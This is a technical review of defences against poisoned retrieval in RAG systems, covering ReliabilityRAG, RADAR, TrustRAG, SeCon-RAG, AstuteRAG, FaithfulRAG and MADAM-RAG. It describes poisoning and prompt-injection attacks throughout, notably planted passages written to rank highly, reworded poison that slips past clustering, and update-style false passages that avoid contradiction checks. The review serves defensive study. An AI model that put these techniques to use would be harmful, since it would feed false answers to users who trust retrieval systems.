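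Shen and colleagues conclude from the reversed verdicts that the defence degrades gradually. But verdicts reversed half the time are random, so the second-to-last row shows how the defence performs with no information about contradictions. With 50 passages, it still reaches 66% and 65% against planted passages at ranks 25 and 50, where almost all the protection must come from rarely sampling low-ranked passages. At rank 1, random verdicts give 42%, about the same as no defence, and the real NLI model adds 12 points.

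With ten passages and an injection at rank 10, random verdicts also do much better than no defence. One likely reason is that a random graph still makes the system delete many passages, often including the planted one. Real contradiction judgements add another 9 to 13 points at ranks 1 and 10.

Shen and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack that targets the NLI step. It makes the model answer "5 or 3", which the NLI model rarely classifies as contradicting "5". With 50 passages and the planted one at rank 1, the attack raised the share of questions for which the planted passage entered the final set from 61% to 72%. Accuracy did not fall, because the model often chose the answer that the honest passages also supported. The attack is less harmful even to an undefended system, so it is a limited test of the defence. The guarantee also assumes that a passage has the same effect alone as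 beside others, and Shen and colleagues leave attacks that break this assumption to future work.

### When the attacker ranks first

Shen and colleagues argue that search rank is a useful sign of reliability because search companies have spent over two decades fighting attempts to manipulate it. An attacker would have to defeat those protections to reach the top of the results, and then get past the contradiction check.

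This argument is reasonable for a web search engine that takes a site's reputation into account. It is much weaker for a system that ranks passages only by their similarity to the question, where a high rank may be a sign of a successful attack. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAGSentinel* that attackers write poisoned passages specifically to rank highly. In the original PoisonedRAG experiment on NQ, planted texts took nearly all of the top five places.

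The experiments don't test the argument directly either. Shen and colleagues reordered Google's results with a separate relevance model, because the snippets were often cut off, and then put the planted passage at a rank of their choice. The tests therefore show what happens if a planted passage reaches a given rank, but not how hard it is for an attacker to get it there.

Using the ranking protects ReliabilityRAG against low-ranked poison but leaves it more vulnerable to poison near the top. With sampling, the attack success rate for Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA fell from about 22% at rank 1 to 1% at rank 50. RobustRAG, which ignores rank, resisted the rank 1 attack better. For biographies with 50 passages and an injection at rank 1, the sampling version averaged 66 points, below the undefended system's 71.

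An operator can spread the weights more evenly, which slightly helps against attacks at rank 1 and slightly hurts against attacks at lower ranks. Other collections may offer better signals than rank. Shen and colleagues suggest citation counts for academic papers, and the author's seniority or the date of the last update for company documents. These signals are useful to the extent that an attacker can't set them when planting a passage.

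### RADAR: a minimum cut with memory

*RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, ICML 2026), a successor to ReliabilityRAG, replaces the maximum independent set with a minimum cut. Like ReliabilityRAG, it draws an answer from each passage separately, but it uses the NLI probabilities directly instead of turning them into edges at a threshold. It counts agreement as well as contradiction, and rank affects every decision, not only ties.

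RADAR chooses which passages to keep by minimising a total cost:

cost = Σ Sᵢ over dropped passages + Σ Fᵢ over kept passages + Σ Mᵢⱼ over separated pairs

Sᵢ is the cost of dropping passage i, and Fᵢ is the cost of keeping it. Mᵢⱼ measures how strongly answers i and j entail each other, so separating two passages that agree is expensive. The other two costs are

Sᵢ = vᵢ × exp(−i/k)

Fᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ vⱼ

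where i is the passage's rank, Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the contradiction between two answers, and the sums run over all the other passages. The centrality vᵢ, scaled from 0 to 1, is high when an answer agrees with other central answers. With ten passages, the rank factor falls from 0.90 at the top to 0.37 at the bottom.

This quantity equals the capacity of a cut that separates a "keep" terminal from a "drop" terminal in a network. Standard algorithms find the minimum cut exactly, in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of passages. RADAR can therefore handle all 50 passages without sampling.

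If four passages give the answer 5 and two give 3, perfect NLI scores give the honest passages a centrality of 1 and the planted ones 0. The only penalty is 1 for each planted passage kept, so the result is the same as before. In a perfect three-against-three split, all the centralities are equal and the published scaling turns them all into 0. Rank can't break the tie because it only multiplies centrality. Real scores would rarely be exactly equal, so small differences in agreement would decide the outcome. This could favour an attacker whose passages use almost identical wording.

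The second change is a memory of the previous answer to the same question. RADAR adds the old answer to the network as if it were another passage, and updates its support using Bayes' rule:

new support = πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L))

where π is the old answer's average support in the previous retrieved set and L is its average support in the new one. Suppose that last year's answer was "5" and π was 0.7. If L is also 0.7, the new support is 84%. If most new passages say that all six towers are complete and L falls to 0.2, the support drops to 37%. RADAR calculates the case against the old answer in the same way from the contradiction scores. It needs only about a kilobyte per question because it doesn't store old passages.

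Chen, Lyu and colleagues compared RADAR with ReliabilityRAG using DeepSeek as the language model. To test memory, they built a set of 500 questions whose answers can change from year to year, and gave ReliabilityRAG all the passages from earlier years. Each cell gives accuracy, then ASR.

| Test | ReliabilityRAG | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, injection at rank 1 of 10 | 69% / 15% | 69% / 11% |
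| RealtimeQA, injection at rank 1 of 50 | 67% / 18% | 72% / 5% |
| RealtimeQA, injections at ranks 1 to 3 of 50 | 44% / 50% | 61% / 30% |
| TriviaQA, injection at rank 25 of 50 | 76% / 8% | 70% / 16% |
| Changing answers, no attack | 71% / – | 74% / – |
| Changing answers, injection at rank 1 of 50 | 54% / 43% | 64% / 18% |

RADAR mainly does better than ReliabilityRAG when the attack is at the top of a long list, where rank-weighted sampling is weakest. ReliabilityRAG still does better in some tests where the poisoned passages rank lower, because it rarely samples them. With 50 passages, RADAR took 87 seconds per question and ReliabilityRAG took 43. Both times are far longer than those Shen and colleagues measured, and generating the separate answers took up nearly all of the time.

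RADAR still needs honest passages to form the dominant group. For one football question, Google returned only one informative passage for 2015, and an attack succeeded by replacing it. For 2016, the only informative passage was at rank 2. With an attack at rank 1, RADAR discarded the correct new evidence and kept the outdated answer from its memory.

A false majority can also arise without an attacker. Maria Ressa and Dmitry Muratov shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, but many passages described the winners unclearly, and the model extracted only Ressa's name from them. These incomplete answers agreed with one another and outweighed the complete one, so RADAR gave the wrong answer.

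## SeCon-RAG: asking a language model to judge which passages conflict

A language model with prior knowledge of both Nobel laureates might have caught RADAR's mistake. *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, uses a language model in this way. The model checks whether each passage fits the question, the other passages and what the model learned in training. ReliabilityRAG instead uses a separate NLI model that compares only the answers. SeCon-RAG's design closely follows an earlier defence called TrustRAG.

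### TrustRAG: clustering, then memory

An attacker who plants several passages for one question usually has a language model write them all from the same prompt. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, observed that such texts are nearly identical, so their embeddings lie close together. Their system works as follows:

1. K-means clustering, which assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, splits the retrieved passages into two groups.
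2. The system deletes a group if its members are too similar in meaning and wording.
3. The language model writes up to 50 words about the question from parametric knowledge, or says that it doesn't know.
4. The model combines this text with the remaining passages. It keeps what is consistent and drops passages that conflict, are irrelevant or seem to dictate an answer.
5. The model compares the result with its own knowledge and gives a final answer.

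In a later version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues explain that more than two groups would only split the honest passages artificially.

Step 2 measures shared wording with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common, allowing gaps. In its usual form, the score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the combined length of the texts. "Three of the six towers are complete" and "three of the six central towers are now complete" share seven words in order and have 16 words in total, so they score 14/16, or 0.875, which is above the step's threshold of 0.25.

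Without the ROUGE-L test, clustering deletes about half of the passages from clean sets, because K-means always produces two groups and one always looks tighter. With the test, Zhou and colleagues kept 85% of clean passages on NQ, 82% on HotpotQA and 71% on MS-MARCO, so a system that is not under attack still loses a considerable share of its passages.

The clustering stage detects groups of poisoned passages well but usually misses single ones. On NQ, its F1 score for detecting poisoned passages was 97.5% when five were planted and 3.1% when one was. This is partly deliberate, because Zhou and colleagues would rather leave one poisoned passage for the second stage than delete the clean passages grouped with it. With Llama 3.1 and one planted passage, the attack success rate was 50% after the first stage alone and 9% after both stages.

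An attacker can also vary the wording of the planted texts. When Zhou and colleagues used different prompts to write them, five such texts per HotpotQA question made up 88% of the retrieved set before clustering and 50% afterwards. The final ASR was 18%, compared with 4% for the ordinary planted texts. They argue that attackers face a trade-off, because varied texts escape the clustering but mislead the model less. The HotpotQA result suggests that this trade-off exists, but that varied wording can still help the attacker.

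### Entities, intent and relations

SeCon-RAG adds a step that turns each passage into a structured summary. Si and colleagues call this step the Entity-Intent-Relation Extractor. A language model reads the passage and lists three things:

- the entities, such as names, dates, places and technical terms
- the intent, meaning the passage's main claim in one sentence
- the relations between entities, written as triples

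For an article about *L'Oiseau Blanc*, a French biplane that disappeared in 1927, the triples include ("L'Oiseau Blanc", "Charles Nungesser", "flown_by") and ("L'Oiseau Blanc", "Ireland", "last_seen_over"). The entities are the nodes of a graph, and the relations are its edges. Unlike ReliabilityRAG's contradiction graph, which connects passages, this graph represents the contents of a single passage.

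Si and colleagues argue that accurate documents produce dense, well-connected graphs, while poisoned ones produce sparse graphs with isolated claims. They illustrate this with documents about who flew *L'Oiseau Blanc*. But an encyclopedia article yields more relations than a short planted text, so the difference may partly reflect length. An attacker could also copy the whole article and change only the pilot's name, which would leave the graph's shape unchanged.

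### Two tests that must agree

The first stage of SeCon-RAG deletes a passage only if it fails both a clustering test and a semantic test. The clustering test measures how similar a passage's embedding m(d) is to the centre μ of its cluster. In the semantic test, a language model compares the passage's graph with the graphs of ten documents that Si and colleagues checked by hand for each question set.

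The paper is inconsistent about which passages fail the clustering test. The prose describes removing those that lie too close to a centre, which makes sense for near-identical poison. The printed formula for the set to be filtered is

D_cluster = { d : sim(m(d), μ) ≤ τ_cluster }

and the system then deletes the passages that are in both this set and the corresponding semantic set. Taken literally, this would delete passages *far* from a centre and spare the tight groups. The pseudocode in the appendix reverses the inequality and agrees with the prose:

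delete d if sim(m(d), μ) > τ_cluster and semantic score < τ_semantic

The formula therefore looks like a misprint.

The semantic score has a similar problem. In the formulas, it runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the passage is closer to the verified documents. In the printed prompt, it runs from 0 to 10, and 10 means highly misleading. In the paper's examples, an accurate passage about Elvis Presley's "Can't Help Falling in Love" scores 2, and a poisoned one that credits Frank Sinatra with a famous version scores 8. A working implementation must reverse the scale, because dividing these scores by ten and applying a threshold of 0.3 would flag the accurate passage and accept the poisoned one.

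The same examples raise doubts about what the verified documents contribute. The reference document in the prompt is the article about *L'Oiseau Blanc*, which the model's output describes as unrelated to either song passage. The model still labels one passage factually accurate and the other a confident false claim. That judgement must come from parametric knowledge or from the gushing tone of the Sinatra passage. Ten documents can hardly cover the topics of a whole question set, so the model probably makes most comparisons without a relevant reference document.

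Deleting a passage only when both tests flag it protects genuine passages but misses more planted ones. Suppose that each test flags 20% of genuine passages and 90% of planted ones, and that their errors are independent. Together they would delete only 4% of the genuine passages but 81% of the planted ones. This protection matters because the clustering test can be badly wrong for small clusters. If a passage is alone in its cluster, it is its own centre, so its similarity to the centre is 1 and the test always flags it.

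As described in the paper, the first stage runs on the whole corpus before retrieval. Each of the 2.7 million texts in the NQ corpus would need one model call for extraction and another for scoring. The running times below are far too short for that many calls, so the experiments presumably applied the tests to a small set of candidate passages.

### The planted passage about the basilica

The passage claiming that three of the six central towers are complete shows how the two stages fit together. The extractor might produce this summary:

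- Entities: Sagrada Família, central towers, 3, 6
- Intent: three of the six planned central towers are complete
- Relations: ("Sagrada Família", "6 central towers", "plans"), ("3 central towers", "complete", "status")

Suppose the thresholds are 0.88 for clustering and 0.3 for the semantic score, both within the ranges that Si and colleagues tested. If the planted passage shares a cluster with legitimate passages and its similarity to the centre is 0.80, it passes the clustering test. It then stays in the set even if its semantic score is only 0.1.

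If the attacker plants five near-copies, their similarity to the centre might be 0.96, and the clustering test flags them. Whether the system then deletes them depends on the semantic score. If the language model has learned the true number of towers, it might give a score of 0.1, and the system deletes all five copies. Otherwise it might give 0.5, and the system keeps them.

In the second stage, the language model checks each remaining passage for three kinds of consistency:

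- **With the question.** The planted passage is about exactly the right towers, so it passes.
- **With the other passages.** It conflicts with a passage that says five towers are complete. It doesn't conflict with one that says work has started on five.
- **With the model's own knowledge.** The result depends on what the training data contained. If it ended when only three towers were complete, this check supports the planted passage and counts against an honest report of five.

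The model then labels each passage as poisoned, conflicting, irrelevant or trustworthy, and answers from the trustworthy ones. Si and colleagues set no fixed rule for weighing the three checks. They prompt the model to consider the intent, entities and relations, and to decide which information is most reliable. The lack of a fixed rule lets the model use context that an NLI score would miss, but it rules out the kind of guarantee RobustRAG offers.

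### Results on three question sets

Si and colleagues tested SeCon-RAG on NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO with five models: Mistral-12B, Qwen-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They used two attacks, prompt injection and PoisonedRAG, and ran PoisonedRAG at poisoning rates from 20% to 100%. The defences they compared it with included TrustRAG and AstuteRAG, which also combines retrieved passages with the model's own knowledge.

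The next table averages their results over the five models and three question sets. Each cell gives accuracy, then ASR.

| Test | No defence | AstuteRAG | TrustRAG | SeCon-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.3% / – | 78.3% / – | 81.8% / – | 87.4% / – |
| Prompt injection | 48.6% / 45.9% | 67.9% / 19.0% | 79.7% / 1.1% | 82.5% / 1.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, 20% | 47.2% / 44.3% | 74.1% / 13.3% | 77.0% / 12.4% | 80.8% / 9.2% |
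| PoisonedRAG, 100% | 11.2% / 86.6% | 56.8% / 35.0% | 76.7% / 2.9% | 80.4% / 2.8% |

SeCon-RAG is about 3 to 4 points more accurate than TrustRAG under attack, but its attack success rate is clearly lower only at 20% poisoning. The lighter attack succeeds more often against both systems, which is consistent with clustering being weak against a single planted passage.

SeCon-RAG was less accurate than TrustRAG in three of the 45 combinations of model, question set and attack, and had a higher ASR in nine. The table below includes some of these cases.

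| Test | AstuteRAG | TrustRAG | SeCon-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HotpotQA, 20% | 65.9% / 21.8% | 71.8% / 14.5% | 72.7% / 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, HotpotQA, 20% | 77.3% / 14.5% | 85.5% / 10.0% | 83.6% / 5.5% |
| Qwen, NQ, 20% | 60.5% / 17.3% | 64.5% / 24.5% | 70.9% / 21.8% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA, 100% | 67.3% / 24.1% | 80.9% / 2.7% | 83.6% / 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1, HotpotQA, 100% | 46.8% / 47.0% | 67.3% / 3.0% | 72.0% / 10.9% |
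| Mistral, MS-MARCO, 100% | 32.7% / 58.2% | 91.8% / 0.0% | 88.2% / 0.0% |
| Qwen, NQ, prompt injection | 56.4% / 17.3% | 67.3% / 0.6% | 73.6% / 8.2% |

Many of the scores are multiples of 1/110, which suggests about 110 questions per test. Si and colleagues report an error of plus or minus 1% for averages over several runs, but their tables differ by much more. For prompt injection on NQ with Llama 3.1, the ASR is 2.7% in the main results but 19% at every setting when they varied the two thresholds. They may be right to conclude from the threshold tests that the exact settings hardly matter, but the gap between the tables is larger than most of SeCon-RAG's advantages over TrustRAG.

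The extra judgements also take time. On NQ at 100% poisoning, SeCon-RAG took 1.06 minutes per batch of questions and TrustRAG took 0.67. The difference is about 23 seconds, although Si and colleagues report it as 10. TrustRAG itself took roughly twice as long as an undefended system in its original tests.

### Which parts do the work?

Si and colleagues removed each stage in turn, using Mistral-12B. These are the results for HotpotQA at 100% poisoning:

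| Version | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 74% | 8% |
| Without the first stage | 71% | 25% |
| Without the second stage | 68% | 56% |

The second stage matters more, at least for keeping out the target answer. The last row adds up to 124%, so some answers must have counted as both correct and successful attacks, perhaps because they mentioned both the right name and the false one. The true loss of accuracy without the second stage may therefore be larger than 6 points.

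Si and colleagues also evaluated the first stage's two tests separately and together. Averaged over nine experiments with Mistral-12B, the ASR was 6.4% with clustering alone, 5.4% with the semantic test alone and 3.6% with both. They see this as proof that the tests complement each other. But the combination deletes only passages that fail both tests, so it can't remove more poison than either test alone. Any real improvement would have to come from keeping more clean passages, which then help the second stage. On HotpotQA at 100% poisoning, where there should be few clean passages to keep, each test alone did slightly better than the combination.

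Removing the structured extraction raised the average ASR from 3.6% to 7.1% and lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. Removing the ten verified documents instead raised the average ASR to 7.8%. Given the differences between tables, these results offer only weak support for the idea that the system works because of its semantic graphs. A simpler explanation is that a capable language model asked to look for false claims can often recognise those that contradict what it learned in training.

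### What 100% poisoning means

Zhou and colleagues define the poisoning rate as the number of planted texts per question divided by the number of passages the retriever should return, which is five in most of their tests. At 20% the attacker adds one text per question to the corpus, and at 100% the attacker adds five. Genuine passages can still be among the five retrieved, so a rate of 100% does not necessarily mean that every retrieved passage is false. SeCon-RAG's tests use the same scale, and undefended systems give similar results in both sets of tests, so the term very likely has the same meaning there.

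Zhou and colleagues also measured what share of the retrieved passages were poisoned. The table shows this share at a nominal poisoning rate of 100%.

| Planted text | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with the user's question | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| Omits the question | 48% | 99% | 36% |
| Written with varied prompts | 29% | 88% | 20% |

The main experiments in SeCon-RAG leave the question out of the planted texts. As a result, more than half of the passages retrieved on NQ and MS-MARCO were unpoisoned at "100% poisoning", and the corruption fraction was closer to 50% or 40%. The planted texts filled almost the whole set only on HotpotQA.

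This makes HotpotQA the best test of what happens when no unpoisoned passages remain. A correct answer must then come mainly from the model's parametric knowledge. Zhou and colleagues measured how much three models could answer from that knowledge alone by asking them the same questions without any passages.

| Model | Question set | No passages | Clean passages, no defence | TrustRAG at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
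| Mistral-12B | HotpotQA | 57% | 78% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 38% | 71% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | HotpotQA | 64% | 82% | 81% |
| Mistral-12B | NQ | 70% | 69% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NQ | 70% | 71% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | NQ | 76% | 76% | 81% |

On NQ, clean passages made almost no difference to accuracy. A defence could ignore every retrieved passage, so that poisoned ones had no effect, and still match the ordinary system's accuracy. High robust accuracy on these questions is therefore poor evidence that a defence can find the truth among conflicting passages.

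The HotpotQA results are harder to explain. TrustRAG scored 17 to 29 points above the same models without passages, although almost all of its passages were false. The gain can't have come from weighing honest passages against planted ones, but TrustRAG's extra steps may help the models recall and combine facts. The planted texts could also contain true background information, or help the models answer by elimination, since some HotpotQA questions have only two possible answers.

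Results for different model sizes also suggest that the models answer partly from memory. On HotpotQA at 100% poisoning, TrustRAG's accuracy rose from 41% with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters to 57% with 3 billion, 67% with 8 billion and 81% with 70 billion. Larger models also reason better, but Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to more informative internal knowledge. SeCon-RAG's average accuracy barely changes between 20% and 100% poisoning, as expected if most of its answers don't depend on the honest passages.

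In one TrustRAG case study, a user asks how many seasons there are of *The O.C.*, an American television series. Two planted passages say five, and the first stage deletes them. The three genuine passages don't answer the question, because one covers a comedy sketch and the others discuss pepper spray, whose active ingredient is also called OC. The model writes from memory that there were four seasons, and the next step discards the passages as irrelevant and keeps the model's own text. In the final step, the model treats this text as external information and judges it reliable because it matches the model's internal knowledge. The answer is correct, but the model has checked the text only against the knowledge it came from.

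### Questions the model has not memorised

A model's memory helps least with the topics that most need retrieval, such as recent news or a company's internal documents. *EcoSafeRAG* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that relying on the model's internal knowledge, as most existing defences do, conflicts with the purpose of RAG. It proposes examining the diversity of the retrieved context instead.

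Suppose an employee asks about a company's current travel allowance, and every retrieved passage gives the same false figure. No defence can recover the right figure, so the best outcome is a refusal. SeCon-RAG can't check the figure against the model's knowledge, because the model doesn't know the allowance, and the passages all agree with each other. The system might still reject them as near-copies, but only if the semantic test flags them too. An average accuracy of 80% at 100% poisoning provides almost no information about this case. Reporting the ASR separately for questions that the model gets wrong without retrieval would be more informative.

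The closest evidence comes from RAMDocs, a collection of questions with ambiguous names and conflicting documents. Llama 3.3 70B answered 5.8% of them correctly without passages. Accuracy was 32.6% with ordinary RAG, 31.8% with AstuteRAG and 39.6% with TrustRAG. TrustRAG can therefore help when the model has little relevant knowledge, but its 7-point gain over ordinary RAG is much smaller than its gains on the standard question sets. The low score without passages may also partly reflect the ambiguity of the questions, since a model can answer correctly about one person and still miss another with the same name.

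## When false text contradicts nothing: conflict resolution tested with supposed updates

What a model learned in training can provide evidence against a passage that misreports older facts, but it doesn't cover later events, and the other retrieved passages may be just as old. An attacker can exploit this gap with update-style poison, which is consistent with the known facts but adds a supposed later event that changes the answer. Such text is hard to handle during conflict resolution, when a system compares pieces of evidence and decides which to trust before it answers.

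### The limit of a contradiction check

A new passage fails a contradiction check only if it can't be true together with everything the system already accepts from the model's memory and the other passages. Suppose the system accepts that five of the six central towers were complete in spring. A passage saying that only three were complete in spring would fail the check, but one saying that builders finished the sixth tower in autumn would pass. Combined with what the system already accepts, the second passage implies that all six towers are now complete, which changes the answer to six.

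A genuine report about the sixth tower would have the same form, and might have the same wording. A check that uses only the text must then treat the true and the false report alike. If a share p of such reports is false, and the system rejects them with probability r, its error rate is

error = r(1 − p) + (1 − r)p

The first term counts true updates that the system rejects, and the second counts false ones that it accepts. If 5% of the reports are false, a system that rejects every report is wrong 95% of the time, and one that accepts every report is wrong 5% of the time. An operator may consider an attacker's lie far worse than an outdated answer, but changing r only reduces one error by increasing the other. Planted text often differs from real news in style or plausibility, so a filter may do better in practice, but it would be relying on those differences rather than on contradiction.

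ReliabilityRAG's contradiction graph would detect the conflict between the answers "5" and "6", but it favours the larger group, which is usually out of date when the news is recent.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that whether a model should revise its answer depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be correct. By this standard, accepting a well-supported report that later proves false can be reasonable. A resolver should then be judged by how well it weighs the support, which is harder to measure than the share of correct answers.

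### AstuteRAG, FaithfulRAG and MADAM-RAG

AstuteRAG, the system of Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, compares the retrieved passages with what the model remembers:

1. The language model writes a passage about the question from memory, or writes nothing if it has no reliable information.
2. The system adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as memory or external.
3. The model groups passages that agree, separates groups that conflict, and drops irrelevant text.
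4. It proposes an answer for each group, compares their reliability, and chooses one.

With Google results for about 1,000 questions, AstuteRAG raised the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 55.5% to 61.7%. When the model gave different answers with and without retrieval and one of them was right, AstuteRAG picked the right one about 80% of the time. The model's memory was right in 47% of these conflicts and the retrieved text in 53%, so always trusting one of them would have been right only about half the time. However, these conflicts came from ordinary poor search results, not from text written to win the comparison. Removing the source labels lowered accuracy in one test only from 59.2% to 58.6%.

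Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, had nearly the opposite concern, which was that models cling to their memories when the retrieved text disagrees. Their system works as follows:

1. The model lists what it would need to know, writes a short text from memory, and breaks it into separate facts.
2. The system cuts the retrieved text into chunks and selects those whose embeddings are closest to these facts.
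3. The model answers from the selected chunks and judges whether the answer is reliable and complete. If it isn't, the model brings in more of the retrieved text. It then reasons its way to a final answer.

In one test, FaithfulRAG raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 69.5% to 86.3% on a version of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with passages that contradict what models have learned. The test counts the answer in the passage as correct, so the system scores well by giving that answer even when it conflicts with what the model learned.

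MADAM-RAG, from Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, handles questions that may have several right answers. A question about Michael Jordan's year of birth could refer to the basketball player, born in 1963, or to a professor born in 1956, while another passage might give a false year. The system holds a debate:

1. A separate copy of the model, called an agent, answers from each passage alone.
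2. An aggregator, which is another call to the model, compares the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation.
3. Each agent reads the explanation and keeps or revises its own answer. The debate ends after three rounds, or earlier if no agent changes its answer.

On FaithEval, a set of questions with conflicting passages and one right answer, MADAM-RAG raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 27% to 43%. In another test, MADAM-RAG became less accurate as the number of false passages rose from one to three, though it remained more accurate than the alternatives.

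### One planted passage against each resolver

*PURPOSE*, from August 2026, tested update-style poison against all three resolvers, using five language models and 100 questions from each of NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The team added one planted passage per question to the corpus, and the retriever returned five passages.

DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the five models, labelled each answer as supporting the right answer, the target answer, both or neither. An answer that treats both as plausible counts towards accuracy and the ASR, so the two can add up to more than 100%. The researchers checked 300 of the labels by hand and agreed with 293.

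The same model also rated how strongly each planted passage conflicted with known facts, on a scale where 0 means no conflict, 1 a coherent update, 2 a doubtful reconciliation and 3 direct conflict. The update-style passages averaged 1.1 to 1.3 on the three question sets, and PoisonedRAG's averaged 2.6 to 2.9. Nearly all the update-style passages still supported the target answer. These scores confirm that the update-style passages read as coherent updates, as intended, but the reference facts came from a language model and not from the honest passages that each resolver had to compare.

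Perplexity filters would also have little signal for detecting the update-style passages, which had an average perplexity of 22.6, compared with 37.3 for PoisonedRAG. *PURPOSE* gives no figure for honest passages, so it is unclear how many update-style passages a filter could catch without also removing honest ones.

The next table averages the results over the five models and three question sets.

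| System | Clean accuracy | ASR, PoisonedRAG | ASR, update-style | Accuracy under the update-style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resolver | 77% | 50% | 76% | 22% |
| AstuteRAG | 89% | 9% | 38% | 61% |
| FaithfulRAG | 74% | 49% | 79% | 19% |
| MADAM-RAG | 59% | 17% | 33% | 54% |

AstuteRAG stops almost all PoisonedRAG attacks, which contradict the model's memory, but the update-style attack succeeds about four times as often as PoisonedRAG does. AstuteRAG is still much better than no resolver, and it improves clean accuracy by 12 points, though part of that gain probably comes from the model answering from memory.

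The ASRs include questions for which the planted passage never reached the model. The retriever returned it for 83% of NQ questions, all HotpotQA questions and 73% of MS-MARCO questions. Excluding the questions where it wasn't retrieved raises the average ASR against AstuteRAG on NQ from 39% to 45%. PoisonedRAG's passages reached the model more often, so better retrieval doesn't explain the advantage of the update-style text.

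### A check that finds no conflict

FaithfulRAG gave no protection on average against the update-style attack. In 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, the attack succeeded at least as often with FaithfulRAG as without any resolver. With Qwen3.5-Plus on NQ, adding FaithfulRAG raised the ASR from 60% to 79%. FaithfulRAG did no better against PoisonedRAG, where its average ASR was within one percentage point of the undefended system's.

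This result reflects FaithfulRAG's purpose more than a flaw in its execution. The method is designed to make models accept retrieved text that conflicts with their memory, and a planted passage is also retrieved text. *PURPOSE* calls it a safeguard against poisoning, but FaithfulRAG's own tests did not reward resistance to poisoning.

One case from *PURPOSE* shows how each resolver handles the same passage. The question is who has been named Most Valuable Player most often in the NBA, the American basketball league. The right answer is Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six awards, and the target answer is Michael Jordan, who has five. According to the planted passage, a later revision of the official record moved one award from Abdul-Jabbar to Jordan.

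- **AstuteRAG:** The model wrote from memory that Abdul-Jabbar has six awards and rated its confidence as high. It then answered "Michael Jordan".
- **FaithfulRAG:** The model listed six awards for Abdul-Jabbar and five for Jordan. It treated the supposed revision as newer information, recorded no conflict, and answered "Michael Jordan".
- **MADAM-RAG:** The aggregator at first dismissed the revision as hypothetical. Four agents settled on Abdul-Jabbar, but the agent with the planted passage didn't give way, and the final answer named both players.

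The first two cases show that the model must both recall the right fact and determine whether it is still current. "Abdul-Jabbar has six awards" contradicts the planted passage if it describes the present, but not if it describes the record before the revision. The model's answers followed the second reading, which is correct whenever a revision is real.

### Debate without a verdict

MADAM-RAG had the lowest average ASR for update-style poison, but partly because it answered fewer questions correctly. Its clean accuracy was 18 points below the undefended system's. Averaged over the three question sets, GPT-5.2's clean accuracy fell from 83% to 37%, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell by only a point.

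GPT-5.2's low attack success rate (ASR) with MADAM-RAG is therefore weak evidence of protection. The ASR on NQ was 21%, but 56% of the answers under attack supported neither the right answer nor the attacker's target. On MS-MARCO, the model's accuracy was 41% without the planted passage and 55% with it. Adding a false passage would not be expected to raise accuracy if the debate were finding and discarding false evidence.

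Incomplete output may be part of the explanation. The team left Gemini 3 Flash out of a later test of another attack because, in MADAM-RAG, it often reached its output limit before finishing its answer. They do not say whether GPT-5.2 had the same problem in the main tests.

The design also makes undecided answers likely. An aggregator that preserves two birth years for two people named Michael Jordan can also preserve a false answer if one agent keeps defending it. Under the update-style attack, about 15% of MADAM-RAG's answers treated both candidates as plausible, compared with 2% of AstuteRAG's. These answers make up almost half of MADAM-RAG's ASR. A reader who sees both candidates is better off than one who sees only the false one, but still can't tell which is right.

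### Why AstuteRAG worked for some models

The averages hide large differences between models. Each cell below gives the ASR on NQ for PoisonedRAG, then for the update-style attack.

| Model | No resolver | AstuteRAG | FaithfulRAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52% / 82% | 11% / 61% | 55% / 80% | 23% / 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% / 69% | 9% / 11% | 51% / 76% | 10% / 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% / 76% | 5% / 32% | 60% / 78% | 19% / 28% |
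| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% / 82% | 8% / 71% | 41% / 81% | 25% / 57% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 50% / 60% | 3% / 19% | 49% / 79% | 10% / 26% |

With AstuteRAG, switching from PoisonedRAG to update-style poison raised the ASR by 50 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by 2 points for GPT-5.2. With 100 questions, the margin of error is roughly 6 points for a rate near 10% and 10 points for a rate near 50%. The GPT-5.2 result is therefore consistent with no change, while the increase for DeepSeek-V3.2 is far too large to be due to chance.

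AstuteRAG leaves the final comparison to the model, so it can only be as good as the model's judgement. Without a resolver, 69% of the attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded, but the model resisted when AstuteRAG made it write down what it remembered and compare reliability. Llama 3.3 70B went through the same steps and still accepted most of the false updates.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) found a similar divide with a version of CorruptRAG that also presents the false answer as an update. On NQ, AstuteRAG cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 4% for GPT-5.2, but only from 60% to 54% for DeepSeek-V4. Size and price don't fully explain the difference. The rate fell only from 83% to 66% for GPT-5-mini, but from 79% to 20% for the older GPT-4o-mini.

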